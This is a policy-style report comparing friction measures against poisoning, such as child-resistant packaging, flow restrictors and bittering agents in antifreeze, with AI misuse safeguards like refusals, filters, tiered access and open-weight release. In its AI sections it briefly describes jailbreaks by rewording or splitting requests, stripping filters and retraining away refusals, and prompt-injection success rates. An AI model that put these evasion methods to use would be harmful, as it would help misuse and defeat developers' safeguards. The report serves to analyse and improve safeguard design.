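# What consumer poisoning prevention shows about friction-based safeguards against AI misuse

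## How friction is supposed to prevent poisoning and AI misuse

Poison prevention is the branch of public health that tries to keep medicines, cleaning products, pesticides and other dangerous goods from harming people at home or at work. In the United States it relies heavily on the Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970, which requires certain hazardous products to come in containers that young children find hard to open. Poisoning deaths among American children under five fell from 226 in 1970 to 55 in 1985, according to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

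Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar problem. A model that can explain chemistry or find flaws in software helps nearly everyone who uses it, but it could also help a few people do serious harm. Many of the companies' safeguards leave the product on sale but make harmful use harder, as a safety cap does. The poisoning record is long enough to show which obstacles reduced harm and which did not. Its usefulness to AI developers depends on whether the two problems are alike in the ways that matter.

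### Friction and its alternatives

Friction is any measure that makes a harmful act slower, harder or less pleasant without making it impossible. A child-resistant cap is one example. Most children under five cannot open it within a set time and most adults can, but a child who has long enough may still get in. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction* (2025), ranks activities on a scale from what happens by default to what is practically impossible, and argues that small moves along it change behaviour far more than people expect. His main example is sports betting in the United States, where participation rose sharply once betting became easy. The political scientist Margaret Roberts describes Chinese internet censorship as a tax on information in *China’s Great Firewall Is Built on Friction-based Censorship, Says Margaret Roberts*, an article from Stanford's Asia-Pacific research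 centre. People can get around the blocks with a virtual private network, but relatively few do. Both arguments concern large numbers of ordinary people, most of whom want the thing only mildly, so they are much weaker evidence about someone who wants it badly.

Safety engineers treat friction as a second choice, after removing the hazard. The CPSC, the US regulator of consumer products, advises designers to remove the hazard if they can, to put a guard between the user and the hazard if they cannot, and to use a warning only when no guard is feasible. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, the workplace version from the US institute for occupational safety, also ranks eliminating a hazard or replacing it with something safer above barriers. Friction is a kind of guard, whereas a ban or reformulation removes the dangerous ingredient, so nobody has to be kept away from it.

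A warning is meant to change a person's mind without making the act harder. *Reducing Injuries and Their Results* (Baker and Haddon, 1974) describes a careful test of this approach in a US community with two television cables. Viewers on one cable repeatedly saw professionally made messages urging them to wear seat belts, but belt use did not rise.

Baker and Haddon sort countermeasures by whether they act before, during or after the harmful event. Treatment belongs to the last phase, which matters when reading poisoning statistics because better hospital care can reduce deaths even if just as many people swallow the poison. In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell divide responses to AI misuse in nearly the same way. A developer or government can limit who gets a dangerous capability, contain the harm when somebody misuses it, or punish the offender and compensate the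 victim afterwards. Anderljung and Hazell prefer the later stages where these are enough, because limits on capability almost always also hinder some good uses.

Baker and Haddon also argue for passive protection, meaning a safeguard that works without the user having to do anything each time. Purifying a city's water is passive, unlike requiring every household to boil its own. Their seat-belt figures show that safeguards that rely on cooperation often fail. Some 1974 cars would not start until the people in front had handled their belts in the right order, yet only about half the drivers of these cars wore belts, compared with a quarter in cars without the device. By this standard, a child-resistant cap is only partly passive, because an adult has to close it again after every dose.

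### Who meets the barrier

How much friction is enough depends on who encounters it. A toddler exploring a kitchen does not know what is in a bottle and will not come back later with a tool to open it, so a modest obstacle can prevent many poisonings if it is in place when the child gets there.

An adult in a short suicidal crisis can defeat most packaging, so the argument for friction is that it causes delay. Means restriction, which means preventing suicide by reducing access to a dangerous method, can make an attempt less likely, delay it, or lead to a less lethal one, according to the review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*. Many attempts are impulsive, so any of these effects improves the chance of survival, and restriction also protects people who never seek help. *Overview evidence on interventions for population suicide* adds that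 delay gives others time to step in. *Controlling Access to Suicide Means* suggests that restriction may work particularly well where a method is common and people cannot easily replace it with a similar one.

Delay does little to stop a determined user, such as someone dependent on a drug or a hobbyist who treats a chatbot's safeguards as a puzzle. That person will still want the same thing next week, and can experiment or copy somebody who has already found a way through. Even people without a strong motive can get around a safeguard. Baker and Haddon report that when manufacturers fitted 1972 cars with a buzzer and light to remind people about their seat belts, most people found ways around the device.

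Some people want to hurt others, for example by tampering with medicines on a shop shelf, and much of the AI misuse that worries governments is of this type. The victim never encounters the barrier, and the attacker may plan for months, can look for the weakest product on the market, and may need to succeed only once. Evidence that a short delay saves people in a passing crisis therefore doesn't show that friction stops attackers, which would need separate evidence.

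### Refusals, filters, tiered access and open weights

A refusal is an AI model declining a request because it judges the answer harmful. To train models to refuse, developers have human raters score answers and shift the model towards those that score well. They then collect attacks that got through and train against those too. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness in this method as used in ChatGPT. A model that must either comply or refuse, based on what the user seems to intend, does badly when the intent is hidden or the request is dual-use, meaning the same information can serve good and bad ends. For its GPT-5 models, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, switched to training the model to be as helpful as it can while keeping the answer itself safe. OpenAI reports that this gave safer answers to dual-use requests, and more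 helpful answers overall, than an earlier model trained to refuse.

Filters are programs outside the model. One screens what the user types, another screens the answer before the user sees it, and either can block the exchange. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the field, rates filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but notes that users can sometimes still obtain harmful outputs by rewording a request or breaking it into smaller, innocent-looking steps. Researchers call methods of getting past a safeguard jailbreaks. Refusals and filters can also block harmless or even beneficial requests, and refusing such a request is called an over-refusal.

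Tiered access gives stronger capabilities only to users who meet set conditions, such as a verified identity or profession. It resembles a buyer's licence more than a child-resistant bottle cap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the powers an operator keeps by serving a model to identified users: monitoring, slowing down or cutting off those users, and repairing or retiring the model.

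Open-weight models lose most of these safeguards. Anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers on which it runs, and use them outside the developer's control. Users can disable the filters with trivial effort and retrain the model to undo its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the lag between advanced open-weight models and the best closed ones at only several months. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data still protects downloaded copies, because the model has less harmful knowledge for anyone to unlock. This is reformulation rather than friction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

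A child-resistant cap adds an obstacle to a bottle that would otherwise open easily, but dangerous expertise is already hard to acquire, mostly because it takes years of study and tedious work. Mowshowitz argues that AI removes this kind of friction across society, from filing lawsuits to applying for jobs. On that view, a refusal mainly restores friction that the model itself removed.

### Four quantities

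Splitting a barrier's effect into four parts makes it easier to compare a bottle cap with a chatbot filter. This report joins the parts with its own formula, which is a way to keep track of them and not a result from poisoning or AI research.

**harm after / harm before = 1 − c·e·(1 − s) + o**

| Symbol | Name | What it measures | With a medicine cap | With an AI safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
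| c | Coverage | Share of harmful episodes in which the person meets the barrier intact | Falls when adults leave caps loose | Falls when people use copies with the safeguards stripped out |
| e | Stopping rate | Share of those meeting the barrier whom it stops | The child gives up | The user gives up |
| s | Substitution | Share of stopped people who reach equal harm by another route | The child finds another product under the sink | The user turns to a different model |
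| o | Offset | New harm that the barrier causes, as a share of the original harm | Parents trust the cap and leave the bottle out | A worried patient gets no answer and delays care |

In an invented example, c = 0.5, e = 0.8, s = 0.25 and o = 0.05. Out of 100 harmful episodes, 50 meet the barrier, and it stops 40 of them. In 10 of those 40, equal harm occurs another way, so the barrier prevents 30 episodes. It also causes the equivalent of 5 new ones, which leaves 75 (1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.05 = 0.75). The barrier therefore cuts harm by only 25%, even though it stops 80% of the episodes that meet it.

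Building a better lock would not help much. Even with a perfect stopping rate, harm would still be 67.5% of its old level if everything else stayed the same. Raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.9 with the same lock would reduce it to 51%. If substitution rose to 0.875 in the original example, the barrier would not reduce harm.

The formula is crude, and its flaws matter more for AI than for caps. It treats all episodes as equally harmful. Suppose a filter stops 95 of every 100 people who try to misuse a model, but the other five would have caused 60% of the damage. Weighted by harm, its stopping rate is 40%. The four quantities also change together, since a stricter filter may stop more attackers but send more of them to an open-weight model and turn away more patients. The formula counts over-refusals only when they lead to actual harm, so the nuisance and lost work they cause need to be counted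 separately.

Substitution is the hardest of the four to assess. Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), in *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, examined 20 systematic reviews and found that the evidence on substitution varied with the measure. In one review, deaths at public sites with new physical barriers fell by 86% while deaths at nearby sites rose by 44%. Those percentages have different starting counts, so subtracting one from the other does not give the net effect. To find it, evaluators have to count deaths by every method across the whole area.

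### Reading the evidence

Studies rarely measure these quantities directly. They measure outcomes, ranging from laboratory test results through reported exposures and hospital admissions to deaths. In a laboratory test, a panel of children tries to open a package. A pass is evidence about the stopping rate but not about coverage, because every package in the test has been properly closed.

An exposure is a reported contact with a poison, whether or not it caused injury. The National Capital Poison Center's *Poison Statistics National Data 2020* reports that 83% of the exposures reported to US poison centres that year were nontoxic or had at most a minor effect. A preventive measure could therefore halve the number of reported exposures without preventing any of the dangerous ones. The count also depends on whether people call a poison centre.

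Hospital admissions leave out most trivial poisonings, but they are not a substitute for counting deaths. After limits on pack sizes of paracetamol, a common painkiller, Steeg and colleagues found fewer admissions for self-poisoning and mixed evidence on mortality. Deaths among young children are now so few that a change from one year to the next may be due to chance. In the figures for all ages, opioid overdoses are so numerous that they would hide the effect of any change to bottle caps. The National Safety Council counts 75,791 fatal poisonings in the United States in 2024, 24% fewer than the year before, and attributes the rise over the past decade largely to opioid overdoses.

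A before-and-after comparison cannot separate a measure's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the meantime. Child deaths fell by 76%, from 226 to 55, but over the same period the United States also limited the number of tablets in a bottle of baby aspirin and used its poison centres to track childhood poisoning, so the whole drop cannot be attributed to the caps. A control group is a similar group that goes without the measure and shows what would have happened anyway, like the viewers on the other cable in the seat-belt experiment. A cluster-randomised trial assigns the measure to whole villages, schools or clinics at random, which suits safeguards that a community shares.

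Most evidence on AI safeguards so far comes from the bottom of the evidence ladder, where testers attack a model and developers estimate how much effort it takes to defeat its defences. Developers reported that one family of attacks, in which testers slip hostile instructions to the model, became less successful between May 2024 and August 2025, but the success rate within ten attempts remained relatively high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses.

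## Child-resistant medicine packaging since 1970

Medicine packaging has a long real-world record, which AI safeguards lack. Regulators specify how hard a package must be to open, and researchers have tracked the results in people's homes for five decades. Most of the evidence suggests that child-resistant caps save lives. However, one well-known study found no benefit for aspirin, and many of the pills that children swallow today were already out of the bottle when the child found them.

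### What the 1970 Act requires

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act became law in December 1970. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required child-resistant caps on aspirin and some other drugs in 1972, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) later took over the job. The rules now cover about 30 product categories, including nearly all oral prescription medicines, common painkillers, lighter fuel and turpentine.

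eCFR's *Poison Prevention Packaging*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, defines child-resistant packaging as packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time and not difficult for normal adults to use properly. Some children may still get in, so the law requires friction rather than packaging that no child can open. CPSC may not prescribe a particular design, so a company can use a push-and-turn cap, a blister pack or anything else that passes the test, provided it keeps working for as many openings as the product would normally need.

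Congress worried that some elderly and disabled people would be unable to open child-resistant packaging, so it allowed two exceptions. A manufacturer may sell one size of a non-prescription product in an ordinary package if it also sells a child-resistant version and labels the ordinary one for households without young children. For prescription drugs, the doctor or the customer can ask for an ordinary cap. Both exceptions leave some children unprotected, because children also visit households that have no children of their own.

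### The test with children and older adults

The child test uses groups of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, and it works as follows.

1. A tester takes two children to a quiet place they know, such as a room at their nursery school, gives them identical closed packages and asks them to open them.
2. The children have five minutes. They may talk, watch each other, and bang or pry at the package.
3. If either child has not succeeded, the tester opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how.
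4. The tester tells children who have not tried their teeth that they may use them, and both get another five minutes.

At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must still not have opened it after the full ten minutes. For packs that seal each dose separately, only the 80% requirement applies. A child counts as having opened one of these packs only after opening more than eight doses, or a smaller number that could seriously harm a small child.

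The test ends early if the results are clear. Otherwise, the tester adds more groups of 50 children, up to 200 in all, and keeps a running total of the packages opened.

| Children tested so far | Passes if openings are no more than (first 5 minutes / all 10) | Fails if openings reach (first 5 minutes / all 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 / 5 | 11 / 15 |
| 100 | 10 / 15 | 19 / 25 |
| 150 | 18 / 25 | 26 / 35 |
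| 200 | 30 / 40 | 31 / 41 |

In some ways the test is more demanding than ordinary life. The children are older than most of those who swallow medicines, an adult encourages them, and they see how the package opens. But every package starts out properly closed, and the tester takes it away after ten minutes.

The adult panel consists of 100 people aged 50 to 70. Half are 60 or over, and 70% are women. Each person works alone, with only the instructions printed on the package. They get five minutes to open and close one package, then one minute to open and close an identical one. At least 90 of the 100 must open the first package in time, and both open and properly close the second in time.

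The tester gives two ordinary closures to anyone who cannot open the first package, and replaces anyone who cannot manage both. The 90% mark therefore applies to people who can handle an ordinary cap. It is weak evidence about people with severe arthritis, who are among those most likely to ask for an ordinary cap or to leave a difficult one off.

### Why CPSC changed the adult panel

Until the 1990s, the adult panel for testing child-resistant caps consisted of 100 people aged 18 to 45, with a single five-minute test period. Caps could pass this test and still irritate buyers. Among 800 adults in the same age range, 22% to 64% found child-resistant caps difficult to use, depending on the type.

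The rule that changed the panel, CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995), links this difficulty to child poisonings. In a survey of about 3,000 consumers, 313 people had left a child-resistant cap off, and 42% of them said they did so because it was difficult to use. The same reason was given by 43% of the 389 people who had moved the contents to another container and 59% of the 232 who had replaced the cap with an ordinary one. A separate study of children who had swallowed medicines found that 17% of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging but were not in properly closed packaging when the child got them. Another 40% had never been in child-resistant packaging.

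CPSC reasoned that testing packages on a panel of older people would eliminate the stiffest designs, and that adults would then close their medicines more often. It did not change the pass marks for the tests with children. Of the four quantities, it was trying to raise coverage without lowering the stopping rate.

The change took about 15 years. CPSC announced its concerns in 1983 and in 1990 proposed a test panel aged 60 to 75. Commenters objected that results for people over 70 varied too much, and the final rule set the range at 50 to 70. Manufacturers did not have to meet the new standard until January 1998, and products that need metal cans or aerosol containers were still tested with the younger panel.

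### Deaths from prescription drugs and aspirin

Gregory Rodgers, an economist at CPSC, published the main study of prescription drugs in 1996. He compared the yearly rate at which children under five died after accidentally swallowing these drugs with the rate he would have expected without the packaging rule, which took effect in 1974. He adjusted for how much prescription medicine people consumed, since more pills at home mean more chances for a child to find them. He also adjusted for the general fall in accidental child deaths, which would otherwise have made the packaging seem more effective than it was. The death rate was about 45% lower than expected, or about 460 fewer deaths from 1974 to 1992.

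That is about 24 children a year, a large number compared with the 42 American children under five who died of accidental poisoning of any kind in 1992. The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the caps, poisoning deaths would have roughly followed the trend in accidental deaths generally. If hospitals' treatment of poisoned children improved faster than their treatment of other injured children, the model would wrongly attribute some of that improvement to the caps.

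In 2002 Rodgers studied aspirin and again linked the packaging to a lower child death rate. CPSC's public safety notice *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives* estimates that the packaging saved about 700 lives across aspirin and prescription drugs. The analysis behind that figure also accounted for a decline in therapeutic overdoses, which packaging can't prevent because they happen when a caregiver gives a sick child too much medicine.

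In 1984, by contrast, the economist Kip Viscusi had found no significant effect of the 1972 rule on aspirin poisoning rates, while poisonings from painkillers more generally had started to climb. He attributed this to the lulling effect, in which people take less care because they believe a safeguard protects them. Parents who thought of the bottles as childproof might leave them within reach, and become careless with other medicines too. *Consumer Behavior and the Safety Effects of Product Safety Regulation* (Viscusi 1985) reported no downward shift in poisonings from products with safety caps, and more poisonings from related products without them.

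These results conflict even with other research on aspirin. Clarke and Walton (1979), in *Effect of Safety Packaging on Aspirin Ingestion by Children*, compared ingestions before the rule with those two to three years after it. They estimated that the packaging had cut ingestions of baby aspirin by 45% to 55% and of other aspirin products by 40% to 45%.

The estimated effect of safety caps depends on the trend before they were introduced. If, hypothetically, aspirin ingestions had already been falling by 10% a year, they would have been 41% lower five years later even without the caps. In a simple before-and-after comparison, that whole fall would look like the caps' effect. Viscusi instead looked for a drop below the existing trend. This test is stricter, but old bottles stay in cupboards for years, so a new cap may have a gradual effect that is hard to distinguish from a trend.

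Rodgers and Viscusi also measured different outcomes. Rodgers counted deaths, while Viscusi counted poisonings, most of which do little harm. A cap that delays a child for several minutes might not change how many children swallow tablets, but it might reduce how many tablets they swallow before a parent walks in. Deaths would then fall while poisonings did not, so both findings could be correct.

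Children's aspirin adds another complication, because a limit on the number of tablets per bottle arrived at almost the same time as the caps. No one can confidently separate the effects of the two measures. The limit reduced the amount of the drug a child could get by emptying a bottle, so it could have reduced deaths even if just as many children got into the aspirin. Prescription drugs had no such limit, which makes Rodgers's 1996 study better evidence about caps than any of the aspirin research.

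Viscusi's account of the lulling effect combines two kinds of behaviour. Some parents leave a cap off because it is awkward, and others leave a closed bottle on the table because they trust it. CPSC's consumer survey supports the awkwardness explanation, and an easier cap can help with that. The evidence of misplaced trust is more indirect and comes largely from the rise in poisonings from other painkillers, which could also be due to families buying more of them. The lulling effect is plausible, but nobody in this debate observed parents becoming less careful, and for prescription drugs the effect was evidently too small to cancel the benefit of the caps.

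### A controlled trial of paraffin containers

A trial in South Africa avoided some of these problems by having a control group. Paraffin (kerosene) was a common household fuel there, and people often kept it in old cold-drink bottles, so thirsty toddlers mistook it for water. In *The impact of child resistant containers on the incidence of paraffin (kerosene) ingestion* (1994), Krug, Ellis and colleagues gave out 20,000 two-litre containers with child-resistant caps in one rural district, Gelukspan, and none in another, Lehurutshe. Both districts continued their usual health education.

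Krug and colleagues then compared the 14 months from November 1991 with the same months two years earlier. The rate of paraffin ingestion fell by 47% in the district with the containers and did not change significantly in the other. In the later period, Gelukspan had 69 cases and Lehurutshe, with fewer people, had 110. The researchers counted paraffin swallowed from any source, so the 47% fall already accounts for children who gave up on the container and drank from a lamp instead.

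The fall is surprisingly large, given how few people used the containers. Six months after the handout, a survey found that only 43% of households still had an intact one and kept paraffin in it. If those households had been typical, a perfect container could have prevented at most 43% of cases. One likely reason is that health workers had aimed the handout at families with small children, so coverage was probably higher in those homes. The workers' visits may also have made people more careful. Krug and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the container's effect from the campaign's. With only one district in each group, a local change unrelated to the container or the campaign could also have affected the result.

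The new containers failed mostly because somebody had left them open. Health workers learned the circumstances of 43 of the 69 cases, and 13 of those children came from homes with one of the containers. Five of the 13 had drunk from it. In four of those cases, the mother said the container had been open or not properly closed, and only one child had opened the cap. The others had mostly found paraffin in a lamp, a cup, a cold-drink bottle or a neighbour's house.

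No child in either district died of paraffin poisoning between 1988 and 1992, so the trial provides no direct evidence about deaths. It is still good evidence that a physical barrier can prevent children from swallowing a poison where years of health education had not solved the problem.

### How adults undo the barrier

*Circumstances Involved in Unsupervised Solid Dose Medication Exposures Among Young Children* (2020), by Agarwal, Lovegrove and colleagues, reports a survey of callers to five poison centres in Arizona, Florida and Georgia. For eight months in 2017, staff asked people who called about a child aged five or under how the child had got hold of the pills, and 4,496 of the 7,252 eligible callers took part.

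In 51.5% of the cases involving prescription medicines, somebody had already taken the medicine out of its original packaging. It was loose in 34.1% of cases and in another container in 17.4%. For nonprescription products, the combined figure was only 20.8%. The usual explanation for loose pills was that somebody had dropped them, left them out by accident or was about to take them. When the loose pills were meant for a child, nearly two-thirds of callers said somebody had been getting ready to take them.

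Grandparents' medicines were involved in 30.7% of the prescription cases, compared with 7.8% of the non-prescription ones. They were also more likely than parents' medicines to have been moved out of their original container. Across the study, callers described 489 cases in which somebody had moved pills to another container. Two-thirds of these involved pill organisers (boxes with a compartment for each day), and a fifth involved sandwich bags. More than half of the callers who explained why a grandparent's pills had been moved said it was to help the grandparent remember to take them.

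Wang, Hoppe and colleagues found in *Medication organizers (pill minders) increase the risk for unintentional pediatric ingestions* (2017) that the odds of a child accidentally swallowing medicine were 1.8 times as high in households that used a pill organiser. They adjusted for whether the home had prescription medicines, but people who use organisers may simply have more pills. Still, among the children who had swallowed medicine and whose homes had an organiser, 63% had got the pills from it. Telling people to throw their organisers away would have a drawback, since organisers help them take their medicines correctly.

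Poison centres get no calls about children whom a cap stopped, so unprotected pills make up a larger share of their calls than of the pills in people's homes. The 51.5% therefore doesn't show that caps protect only about half of prescription medicines. Suppose 100 children go looking for medicine, 80 of them find a properly closed bottle, and the cap stops 64 of those. Calls would come from the 16 who got through the cap and the 20 who found unprotected pills, so 56% of cases would involve unprotected pills even though caps were in place 80% of the time. Reports of AI misuse have the same gap when they record only the requests that got past the safeguards.

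The study also has biases in the other direction, which Agarwal and colleagues think make their figure for unprotected pills too low. Parents may have been embarrassed to admit that they left pills out, and callers from hospitals, who probably had the more serious cases, were less likely to take part.

### Flow restrictors and single-dose packs

Two newer kinds of packaging do not rely on an adult to close a cap after every dose, which brings them closer to passive protection.

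A flow restrictor is a fitting in the neck of a liquid medicine bottle that narrows the opening or reseals it after use, so that a child who gets the cap off cannot easily drink the contents. American rules already require something similar for certain furniture polishes, whose containers may release only a tiny amount at each squeeze. Manufacturers began adding restrictors to infants' paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) later, in 2011.

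*Ingestion of Over-the-Counter Liquid Medications* (Lovegrove, Weidle and Budnitz, 2019) describes the evidence so far on flow restrictors. In a randomised trial, only 6% of preschool children emptied a bottle with a restrictor, and none of those under three and a half got out even a teaspoonful. In calls to poison centres about paracetamol, children were significantly less likely to have swallowed a medically important amount if the bottle had a restrictor. A restrictor mainly limits how much a child drinks, so it could prevent serious poisonings without reducing the number of calls.

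Adoption of flow restrictors has depended on manufacturers. According to Scientific American's *Why a Safety Device That Can Stop Overdoses by Kids Isn't Widely Used*, there was no government or industry standard at first, and manufacturers introduced various designs. The maker of Tylenol, a leading brand of paracetamol, said that secure storage was the first line of defence, which makes parents responsible for prevention. In 2015 the FDA recommended restrictors or similar features for children's liquid paracetamol, but did not require them. Lovegrove and colleagues found that diphenhydramine, an antihistamine not covered by the recommendation, sent children to emergency departments about as often as paracetamol did per bottle sold.

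Single-dose packs do a similar job for pills. Each tablet stays behind its own child-resistant seal until someone takes it, so there is no cap to leave off and a dropped strip does not scatter pills. Agarwal and colleagues cite studies in which calls to poison centres and emergency visits fell after buprenorphine, a treatment for opioid addiction, and thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, moved to this kind of packaging. These results are encouraging but are weaker evidence than a trial would give, because other things may have changed at the same time.

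An adult can still push the tablets out in advance and put them in an organiser. Agarwal and colleagues suggest perforated packs, so that people can tear off single doses and store them in the organiser still sealed. This would protect children without making older people give up a helpful routine. In 2018 Congress gave the FDA power to require particular packaging for opioids and other drugs with a high risk of abuse, so wider use of such packs would not have to be voluntary.

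### Child deaths from 1972 to 2023

The CPSC publishes a yearly count of American children under five who die of accidental poisoning. The latest figures are in Bragg's *Annual Report on Pediatric Poisoning Fatalities and Injuries* (2025).

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per million children under five |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 216 | 12.64 |
| 1980 | 73 | 4.47 |
| 1990 | 49 | 2.60 |
| 2000 | 28 | 1.48 |
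| 2010 | 28 | 1.39 |
| 2018 | 17 | 0.86 |
| 2021 | 59 | 3.13 |
| 2022 | 97 | 5.23 |
| 2023 | 90 | 4.87 |

Most of the fall in deaths came in the 1970s, when the packaging rules were new, which fits the idea that caps helped. But caps cannot explain all of it, because deaths dropped by 31% between 1972 and 1973, before the rule on prescription drugs took effect and while many homes must still have had old bottles. Figures from before and after 1999 are also hard to compare precisely, because officials changed how they classify causes of death.

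The recent rise is too large for classification or chance to explain. Deaths in 2022 were higher than in any year since 1976, and narcotics account for the increase since 2021. Officials record narcotics deaths under a code that also covers hallucinogens. Deaths under that code rose from 33 in 2021 to 59 in 2022 and 66 in 2023, while deaths under all other codes rose from 26 to 38 and then fell to 24.

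Many people blame illicit fentanyl, a very strong synthetic opioid. In *Statement of Commissioner Peter A. Feldman*, Feldman (2024), a member of the commission that runs CPSC, called it the likely cause of the increase up to 2022 and complained that CPSC had declined to name one in its own report. This was his inference. The death figures don't show it, because the code does not distinguish street fentanyl from a prescription opioid that a child found in an open bottle. Bragg notes that the code may include illegal drugs, and that nobody can tell how many of the deaths better packaging might have prevented without examining the death certificates in detail.

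Some indirect evidence supports Feldman. Emergency visits by young children who had taken narcotic medicines fell in 2023, while deaths under the narcotics code kept rising. Total emergency visits for child poisoning showed no significant trend from 2021 to 2023, which suggests that the poisons had become more dangerous rather than that children were getting into more of them. The death rate from all poisons was highest among babies under one, who are much less able to open a bottle than the four-year-olds in the packaging test. This evidence doesn't identify fentanyl as the cause, but it makes a widespread failure of medicine caps an unlikely explanation.

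If illicit fentanyl is the main cause, the rise in deaths is weak evidence about whether the caps still work. Street drugs never came in child-resistant packaging, so total deaths can rise even while the caps prevent as many poisonings as before. Total AI misuse is a similarly poor measure of an AI company's safeguards if much of that misuse involves open-weight models.

CPSC has not yet published more recent national figures. The March 2025 report is the newest on its *Pediatric Poisonings* page, and *Consumer Product-Related Injuries and Deaths in the United States* (Schroeder, 2026), the agency's general survey of product injuries, also has death estimates only for 2023. Poisoning deaths among Americans of all ages fell in 2024, so deaths among young children may have fallen as well.

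## Bitter additives in antifreeze

A child-resistant cap no longer protects anyone once antifreeze has been poured into an old cup in the garage or has leaked from a car. A bitter additive stays in the liquid, so it ought to help in those cases. Several American states therefore required one in antifreeze. Toddlers in experiments clearly disliked the taste, but researchers found no drop in the number or severity of poisonings under the laws.

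### Why Oregon and California passed laws

The main ingredient of most antifreeze is ethylene glycol, which is toxic and tastes sweet. Denatonium benzoate, best known by the brand name Bitrex, is an aversive agent, a substance that manufacturers add to a product to make it unpleasant to swallow. People can taste it at concentrations as low as 50 parts per billion, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *Taste aversive agents*. Manufacturers also put it in detergents, pesticides and treatments for nail-biting.

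Oregon was the first state to legislate, in 1991. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Legislative findings* state that most poisonings happen while a product is in use rather than in storage, and that many toxic products were exempt from the packaging rules. They also cite the American Association of Poison Control Centers, which had urged manufacturers to use aversive agents as well as child-resistant caps. The current statute, *Aversive agent required* (2021), requires an aversive agent in listed household products made since July 1993.

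The idea for California's antifreeze law came from a family whose puppy had died of antifreeze poisoning. They entered it in a contest for new laws run by Joe Simitian, a member of the state assembly (*Simitian Antifreeze Poisoning Bill to Be Heard in Committee*, 2002). The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17582* requires most antifreeze sold since January 2004 to contain at least 30 parts per million of denatonium benzoate, or an equally off-putting additive. It exempts coolant inside a vehicle being sold and wholesale containers of 55 gallons or more.

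### Taste tests with toddlers

Sibert and Frude (1991), in *Bittering agents in the prevention of accidental poisoning*, offered orange juice containing 10 parts per million of denatonium benzoate to 33 children aged 17 to 36 months. Thirty took some, but only seven took more than 10 grams (about two teaspoons). Sibert and Frude recommended the additive for household products of mild to moderate toxicity.

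*Research on the Effectiveness of Denatonium Benzoate as a Deterrent* (Berning, Griffith and Wild, 1982) reports an earlier experiment with a comparison group. The 108 children, aged 18 to 47 months, received a drink of weak, soapy-tasting liquid either with or without the additive. Those who got the bitter version drank significantly less and were less likely to accept a second taste. Berning and colleagues expected the additive to make a child much less likely to take several swallows of detergent, but not to eliminate the possibility.

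A tolerance for bitterness is unlikely to explain why some children swallow poisons. Other researchers filmed 56 young children with lollipops that contained varying amounts of a different bitter chemical. Children who had previously swallowed something toxic rejected the bitter lollipops much as the others did.

The experiments differ from a real poisoning in other ways. Klein-Schwartz (1991), in *Denatonium benzoate*, noted that there were only three such studies with drinks, and that each child had only one time-limited session with the liquid. A child might also drink more of something that looks and smells pleasant. Nobody could give toddlers antifreeze, so the experimenters used juice and soapy water. The oil company Texaco wrote to the CPSC in 1991 that it had found no evidence that Bitrex made antifreeze aversive. Opponents of a federal bittering law quoted the letter in the House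 Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Antifreeze Bittering Act of 2006* (2006), but it is weaker evidence than a published experiment.

### Poison-centre records under the laws

Researchers used US poison-centre records to compare cases of children under five swallowing antifreeze, 232 from states with a bittering law in force and 6,218 from places or periods without one. The number of ingestions in Oregon and California did not change after the laws. The two groups did not differ in the median amount swallowed, symptoms, outcomes, or how often the children needed hospital admission or intensive care. The researchers concluded that real poisoning data could not justify adding bittering agents to household products.

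A companion study applied the same method to suicidal ingestions, comparing 130 cases under the laws with 3,493 others. It likewise found no significant difference in frequency, amount, treatment or outcome.

Mullins and Horowitz (2004), in *Was it necessary to add bitrex (denatonium benzoate) to automotive products?*, looked more closely at Oregon. From 1987 to 2003 the state's poison centre recorded 332 antifreeze exposures among children under six, or about 20 a year. The annual number did not change after 1995, which they give as the year the requirement began. No child died or suffered a major effect before or after that date, so the law had almost no serious harm to prevent. Doctors gave 12 children an antidote for suspected poisoning by antifreeze or windscreen-washer fluid, but blood tests detected the poison in only one of them, at a level too low to be toxic. Mullins and Horowitz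 also checked coroners' reports for 1994 to 1997 and found no child deaths that the poison centre had missed.

The largest comparison, *Clinical Features of Reported Ethylene Glycol Exposures in the United States* (Jobson, Hogan and colleagues, 2015), covers all ages. It used national records from 2006 to 2013 to compare the 17 states that had passed bittering laws with the other 33 and the District of Columbia. It found no significant difference in the rate of child ingestions, in all ingestions, or in deaths and major effects. Intentional ingestions were more common in the states with laws, but this is weak evidence that the laws did harm. The states may have differed in many other ways, and one borderline result is unsurprising among several outcomes tested.

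### Why the taste made so little difference

A bitter additive can work only after a child tastes the product. Jacqueline Elder of CPSC explained at a 2005 hearing that the agency therefore advised against relying on aversive agents in products that can cause serious injury within a swallow or two (Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, *S. 1110, The Engine Coolant and Antifreeze Bittering Agent Act of 2005*, 2006). These agents suit products that do little harm at first but become dangerous if the child keeps drinking. So bitter additives can help only children who would otherwise have kept drinking and come to harm by doing so.

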